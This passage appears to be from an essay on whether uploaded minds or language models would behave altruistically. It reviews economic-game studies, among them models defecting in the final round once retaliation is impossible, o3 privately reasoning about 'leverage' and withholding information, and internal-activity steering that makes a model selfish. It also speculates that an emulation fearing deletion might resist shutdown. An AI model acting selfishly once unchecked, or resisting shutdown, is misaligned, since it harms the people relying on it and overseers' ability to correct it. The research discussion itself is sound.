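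The result also needs to be replicated. Before collecting the data, the team predicted that psychopathy would be the important trait, but the link was weak and disappeared when they simplified their statistical model. They tested Machiavellianism afterwards. And approving of a fictional scientist's choice to upload himself is different from volunteering to be uploaded. Someone might think the scientist had every right to do it but be horrified at the idea of doing it themselves.

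People could have more sympathetic reasons for wanting to be uploaded, such as a fear of death. Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, cite earlier research in which people who feared death more were more likely to approve of uploading. This motive would be less alarming than a wish to manipulate people, although an emulation terrified of deletion might resist being switched off.

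### Whether screening could correct for this

Screening would have to be very accurate, because every copy would share any flaw the screening missed. Suppose that 16% of volunteers are highly manipulative, and that a test rejects 80% of them and wrongly rejects 20% of everyone else. About 4.5% of those who pass will be manipulative, so a company that fills its whole workforce with copies of one volunteer who passed has about a 1 in 22 chance that every worker is manipulative.

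Even that test may be unrealistically good. The Dark Triad questionnaire asks people how much they agree that they like to manipulate others to get their way, and a manipulative volunteer would know what to answer. Someone hoping to live for centuries would also have a very strong reason to lie, unlike participants in an anonymous survey.

Past behaviour is harder to fake than questionnaire answers, and it may also identify very generous people whom questionnaires miss. In *Is costly punishment altruistic?*, people who had given a kidney to a stranger rated themselves no higher than others on everyday helpfulness or overall empathy. But if a company choosing volunteers announced that it preferred kidney donors, some people would donate in order to be chosen.

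The company could instead approach people who had made such sacrifices before anyone offered to emulate them. This would avoid relying on the people most eager to be uploaded, although those who accepted might still differ from those who refused. The company might also have few people to choose from. Scanning destroys the brain, so healthy people would have to give up the rest of their ordinary lives, and the first volunteers might mostly be people who were already dying.

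## Experiments on AI systems trained on human behaviour

Researchers can already experiment on fast minds derived from people, because copying human behaviour doesn't require a brain scan. Most of these experiments use language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing. The models answer in seconds, anyone can run many identical copies, and they can play the same games that economists give to people. Many models share generously in these games. But developers train models further after they have learned from human writing, and this later training can make them much more or less generous.

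Even without the later training, a language model would be weak evidence about an emulation. It learns what people write without having the brain that made them write it, and it loses nothing by giving away points in a game. Its training data may also include descriptions of the experiment. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, checked for this with a version of the ultimatum game in which a player who rejects an offer gets 40 points instead of the usual zero, so accepting less than 40 is a mistake. Only one of twelve models moved its minimum acceptable offer to 40, and two moved theirs in the wrong direction. In another test, swapping the order of the two options lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points, though such a change would hardly affect a person who cared about her partner.

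### Learning altruism by watching people

One way to give a machine human altruism is to let it observe people and infer what they value. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, tried this with a simple version of the video game Overcooked. Two chefs work in separate kitchens, and each earns 10 points for every onion soup delivered within 60 seconds. The chef on the left has onions close to the stove, while the one on the right has to walk much further for them. The left-hand chef can leave an onion on a counter between the kitchens, but this takes time away from making soup.

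The players were 300 adults in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Earlier research had suggested that Latinos would share more. Everyone started on the left, opposite a chef who kept asking for help and was really a computer program. Latino players shared 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White players shared 0.14.

The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for the rewards that would make people's actions sensible. The program assigns a value to each feature on a list, such as whether the other chef has an onion. It adjusts these values until an agent pursuing them moves around the kitchen much as the people did. On a scale where having onions in the agent's own pot was worth 1, the other chef having an onion was worth 0.27 to the agent that learned from Latino players and 0.08 to the one that learned from White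 players.

The difference between the agents persisted in six new kitchen layouts without more training. It also appeared in a new task, in which an agent with a regular income decides at each step whether to give one unit of money to a poorer agent. But the researchers had specified by hand that money now played the role of onions. Recognising that an old value applies to a new situation is the hard part, so this test provides little evidence about whether a machine could do it alone.

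The learned values also favour generosity only when the agent loses little by it. In the money task, an agent gets a reward of 1 for every step on which it has any money, and loses 1 if its balance falls to zero. Giving away its last unit therefore lowers its reward by 2 on that step, while saving the other agent from having nothing adds at most 0.27. Even an agent that had learned only from acts of sharing, and valued the other's money as highly as its own, would be worse off giving away its last unit.

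The players had little at stake either, since each received about $2 whatever their score. Culture may not explain the whole difference between the groups, because 78% of the White players were women, compared with 52% of the Latino players. A more basic problem is that different motives can produce the same action. One player may share an onion because she wants the other chef to do well, and another because it feels rude to ignore a request. The program has no feature for embarrassment, so it would treat both as concern for the other chef. Many people who give in the dictator game seem to care more about not looking mean than about the recipient. A machine that learned from them might therefore end up kinder than they are.

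### How generous language models are

In the dictator game, language models often give more than people do. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, found that a small version of Meta's Llama gave away 46.4% on average, compared with about 28% for people. When they told it to act as a selfish person, it gave 22.1%.

They then looked for patterns of internal activity that differed between generous and selfish answers, and pushed the model's activity towards one or the other. This worked in games they had not used to find the patterns. In a trust game, the model invested 16.4% of its money without a push, 43.2% with a push towards generosity and 2.8% with a push towards selfishness. The same pushes hardly changed its answers to puzzles that did not involve other people. These results are good evidence that the model's generosity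 is more than a set of memorised answers to famous games. The method is also a risk, because anyone with access to the model's internals could use it to make the model less generous.

Models from different companies differ widely in how often they cooperate. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while people cooperate about 37% of the time in one-round prisoner's dilemmas. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did. The larger models played only against fixed strategies, and usually only once in each condition, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2.1% of the time after its partner had cooperated,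 so uncooperative partners can't explain its low rate.

Cooperation also changed sharply from one model generation to the next. Among OpenAI's smallest models it fell from 50.3% to 1.5%, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. A change in human writing wouldn't explain these opposite trends, so the companies' own training is the likelier cause. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) reports another such change, in a game where two players take turns to pass or to take the larger share. In one version GPT-5.1 always passed, but GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released less than six months later, took the larger share from its third opportunity onwards. These figures are a poor guide to the behaviour of the newer models that all these companies have since released.

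Affonso's most worrying result concerns the last round of a ten-round game, when a partner can no longer retaliate. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than 54% in the ninth, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, whereas people usually cooperate 10% to 20% of the time. Someone who saw only the first nine rounds would have thought both models fairly cooperative. Like a player in the tenth round, a fast mind that stopped needing humans would no longer have to worry about retaliation.

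Asking a model how altruistic it is doesn't replace this kind of test. Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, had 24 models rate their own altruism and then choose between a selfish and a generous option in 17 situations. Their ratings averaged 77.5% of the maximum, but they chose the generous option 65.6% of the time. These figures don't establish Andric's conclusion that models overstate their altruism, because a rating on a seven-point scale and a share of choices measure different things, and the choices were framed as advice to a friend. The more useful finding is that models with higher ratings were not reliably more generous, although 24 models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

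### Whether step-by-step reasoning makes models selfish

Some language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, much like taking extra time to think. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested whether this makes them less cooperative. They took their title from Rand, Greene and Nowak's paper on hurried decisions and used a similar game in which players can contribute to a common fund. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 out of 100 trials when it answered directly, but in 33 when it had to work through 15 steps of reasoning first.

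They also compared models that answer directly with related models that reason first.

| Developer and models | Contributed when answering directly | Contributed when reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1) | 96% | 20% |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking) | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek (V3, R1) | 23% | 0% |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking) | 99% | 93% |

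Selfish reasoning also spread through groups. When two copies of GPT-4o played ten rounds with two copies of o1, GPT-4o contributed less and less, and cooperation in the group fell below 50%. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, while all-o1 groups earned 740.

The content of GPT-4o's reasoning steps explains the drop in the first experiment more simply than extra thought does. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in the example that Li and Shirado give, the last one was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". A person who followed that list would probably contribute less too. Most of the pairs in the table differ in their training as well as in whether they reason. The exception is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for which the researchers only switched reasoning on, and its contributions hardly changed.

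Later studies support this doubt. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven copies of a model play 15 rounds in which they could spend tokens to reward or punish one another. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed an average of 5.4 of its 20 tokens, while Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't reason first, contributed 18.7, about as much as people do. The title attributes the difference to reasoning, but when the researchers ran o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort, its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at the lowest level to 11.1 and then 12.6. More reasoning did not make those groups better off, though. At the highest level they averaged 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished anyone, so punishment must have destroyed more tokens than cooperation created.

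Reasoning had almost no effect on how often the newer models Affonso tested cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated between 39% and 40% of the time with and without reasoning, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5% of the time with it and 28.5% without.

Models can still use reasoning for selfish ends. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes a task in which the models lost nothing by sharing information and sharing it helped the whole group. OpenAI's o3 often withheld it, and words such as "leverage" and "negotiate" appeared 373 times in its private reasoning, although the task involved no market. How much a model reasons probably matters less than the aims it has been trained to reason toward. An emulation would reason with her own habits and aims, so these results give little reason to expect that extra time to think would make her selfish.

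### Long memories and identical partners

Experiments on language models can run for far more rounds than experiments on people. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven models play four games for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds the players could see. Seeing more past rounds reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it could see two past rounds, and 21% of the time when it could see 80.

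The content of the record mattered more than its length. When the researchers replaced it with an invented history of cooperation of the same length, the players mostly cooperated again. A single bad move in the real record could start a series of retaliations, and each one stayed visible for many rounds as evidence against the partner. Requiring the models to reason before each move often made the decline in cooperation worse. But at the longest record length, training one model on examples of reasoning about the future raised its cooperation by 15 to 79 percentage points, depending on the game.

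An emulation who lived for a subjective century would accumulate many grievances, but a faithful one would also forget as people do. Liu and colleagues suggest that forgetting makes it easier for people to forgive, although they cite an experiment in which long records reduced cooperation among people too. If forgetting does help people forgive, an owner who gave an emulation perfect recall to make her better at her job might also make her more vindictive.

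The theory that copies of one person would cooperate especially well gets only partial support. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, told four models either that their partner was another AI or, falsely, that it was the same model. Each model could contribute up to 10 points a round to a fund that grew by 60% before the two players split it equally. A contributed point therefore returned 0.8 points to the contributor, or 1.6 if the partner matched it. A selfish player who expected a copy to make the same choice would have good reason to contribute. When both players had instructions to be selfish, they contributed about 2 to 3 points more if told they were playing themselves. However, when both had instructions to seek the common good, being told this made them contribute up to 2.8 points less, which the theory doesn't explain. Results were mixed when the two players had different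 instructions. Most of the differences shrank to less than a point when the researchers reworded the instructions and stopped repeating them.

No single game seems to capture a model's character. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 94% of its allowance in the games with rewards and punishments and was one of the steadiest cooperators in the 500-round games. In Affonso's experiments, it cooperated 14% of the time after a partner cooperated and 22% after a partner cheated. The rules, partners and instructions differed, but a company that relied on any one of these tests would have badly misjudged the model's behaviour in another.

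### How closely a model can imitate people in general

In *Centaur* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues trained a language model to predict what people do in psychology experiments. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on transcripts of experiments with about 60,000 people, so that it learned to predict each person's next choice from the instructions and that person's earlier choices.

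Many of the same researchers later tested Centaur on a larger collection covering 208,021 people (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*). Centaur's predictions also improved by about 0.28 standard deviations on kinds of task that were not in its training data. This modest gain suggests the model had learned something about people that extended beyond the experiments it was trained on.

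Centaur's success at predicting human choices doesn't show that it reaches its predictions the way people reach their choices. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) criticises Centaur's creators for treating this success as a sign that it shares the mechanisms of human thought. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, Centaur is at best a simulation of human choices. Nobody has shown that its predictions would hold for a mind with great speed or power.

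Models are also better at imitating people's first moves than their reactions to one another. Bin Tareaf found that eight of eleven models contributed about as much as people in the first round of a public goods game, but none matched what people contributed by the end. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested how well 120 pairs of models, each a model before and after its later training, predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games. The earlier version predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. In one-round games, the later version predicted better about four times as often as the earlier one.

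They attribute this to later training, which teaches a model what people approve of. What people approve of is a fair guide to how they act towards a stranger in a single round. Over many rounds, people also bluff, bear grudges and take revenge, which a model that has learned to be agreeable fails to predict. These models therefore imitate people worst in the behaviour that matters most for an emulation, who would spend years among the same colleagues and supervisors.

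*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports that groups of models reproduced the overall level of cooperation in a human experiment, although the individual models followed different rules from the people and varied in different ways.

### Digital twins of individuals

Copying a particular person is harder still. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, made "digital twins" of Americans by giving a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, finances and opinions. They then ran 19 new studies with both the people and their twins, and compared the answers.

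They scored accuracy as 1 minus the average error, measured as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. They also measured whether people who scored higher than others had twins who did the same, using a correlation where 1 is perfect.

| What the model knew about the person | Average accuracy | Correlation with the person |
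|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with answers chosen at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Adding the hundreds of extra answers to the 14 demographic facts made almost no difference to accuracy. It improved the correlation, which still stayed weak. The twins were also not very good at predicting averages. Their mean answer to a question typically differed from the human mean by 0.35 standard deviations, which the researchers compare to estimating the average by asking about ten people.

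This casts doubt on some high accuracy scores. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which introduced the data behind these twins, reported an accuracy of 71.72%, or about 88% of the accuracy with which people repeat their own answers. Most of that accuracy may reflect what people have in common. Similarly, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that models estimating personality from a person's writing often gave scores close to the typical one. This keeps the average error low, because most people are near the average, but it produces poor estimates for unusual people. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

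Peng and colleagues' results are less encouraging than those of Park and colleagues, whose copies came much closer to the people they imitated. Both could be right, because their methods differed. Park and colleagues used two-hour interviews, a newer model and the General Social Survey, which asks about familiar topics, whereas Peng and colleagues deliberately used many new questions. The two studies agree better on how people share money, which is what matters here. Park and colleagues' interviews added little to those predictions.

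Copying only exemplary people would work poorly if the copies reproduced individual differences weakly. Suppose the correlation between people's generosity and their twins' generosity were 0.2, and a company made a twin of a kidney donor whose generosity was two standard deviations above average. Her twin would on average be only about 0.4 standard deviations more generous than other twins. The twin of a cruel man would likewise tend to be milder than he is. Behavioural copies may therefore be safer than the worst people but less kind than the best.

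### How much of the kindness comes from later training

The best test is to compare the same model before and after its later training. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) did this in *Coopshift* for seven families of small open models. Each family had one version trained only to predict text, one also trained on examples of good answers, and one trained further on people's preferences or other rewards. Copies of each version played 200 rounds together.

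Later training made these models less cooperative. In a public goods game with the most favourable payoffs, the first versions contributed 60% of the time, the second 43% and the third 42%. Showing the players 40 past rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the first versions, 8 in the second and 11 in the third.

In a donation game, the first versions of the models cooperated 53% to 54% of the time, whether the benefit of a donation was large or small. Choosing at random would give almost the same result. These versions may have understood the game too poorly to be either kind or selfish, and later training may have taught them to notice which choices benefited them. The results therefore don't show that human writing produces kind models and that companies then make them less kind.

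In other cases later training clearly makes models more generous. *Social Priors* (2026) reports that OLMo, an open model, sent $2.30 on average to a stranger in a trust game. It sent $3.40 after training on helpful behaviour and $1.10 after training on antisocial behaviour. The antisocial version predicted a slightly larger repayment than the helpful one did, so pessimism about the stranger doesn't explain why it sent less. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that training models to follow instructions made some give more weight to personal preferences and others give more weight to cultural norms.

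Human writing contains both kindness and selfishness, and a model probably learns to reproduce either. Later training has a large influence on which one appears. Nobody can say exactly how large that influence is for the most cooperative commercial models, because their developers haven't released the versions from before that training. But models' generosity varies too much, both between companies and within them, to be treated as simply inherited from people. An emulation would get her kindness from a different source, so a language model's kindness or selfishness is weak evidence of whether she would be kind.

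Human biases don't carry over reliably either. Binz and colleagues report that early language models made many of the same errors of judgement as people, and that these tended to fade in newer models that had more training after the initial stage. The digital twins were also more rational than the people they copied. Other biases grew, such as omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than the same harm caused by doing nothing. In research cited by Affonso, this bias shifted people's moral choices by 5 percentage points and those of language models by 45, and the researchers traced the increase to later training. A machine with a bias that strong might stand by during a disaster that most people would try to prevent.
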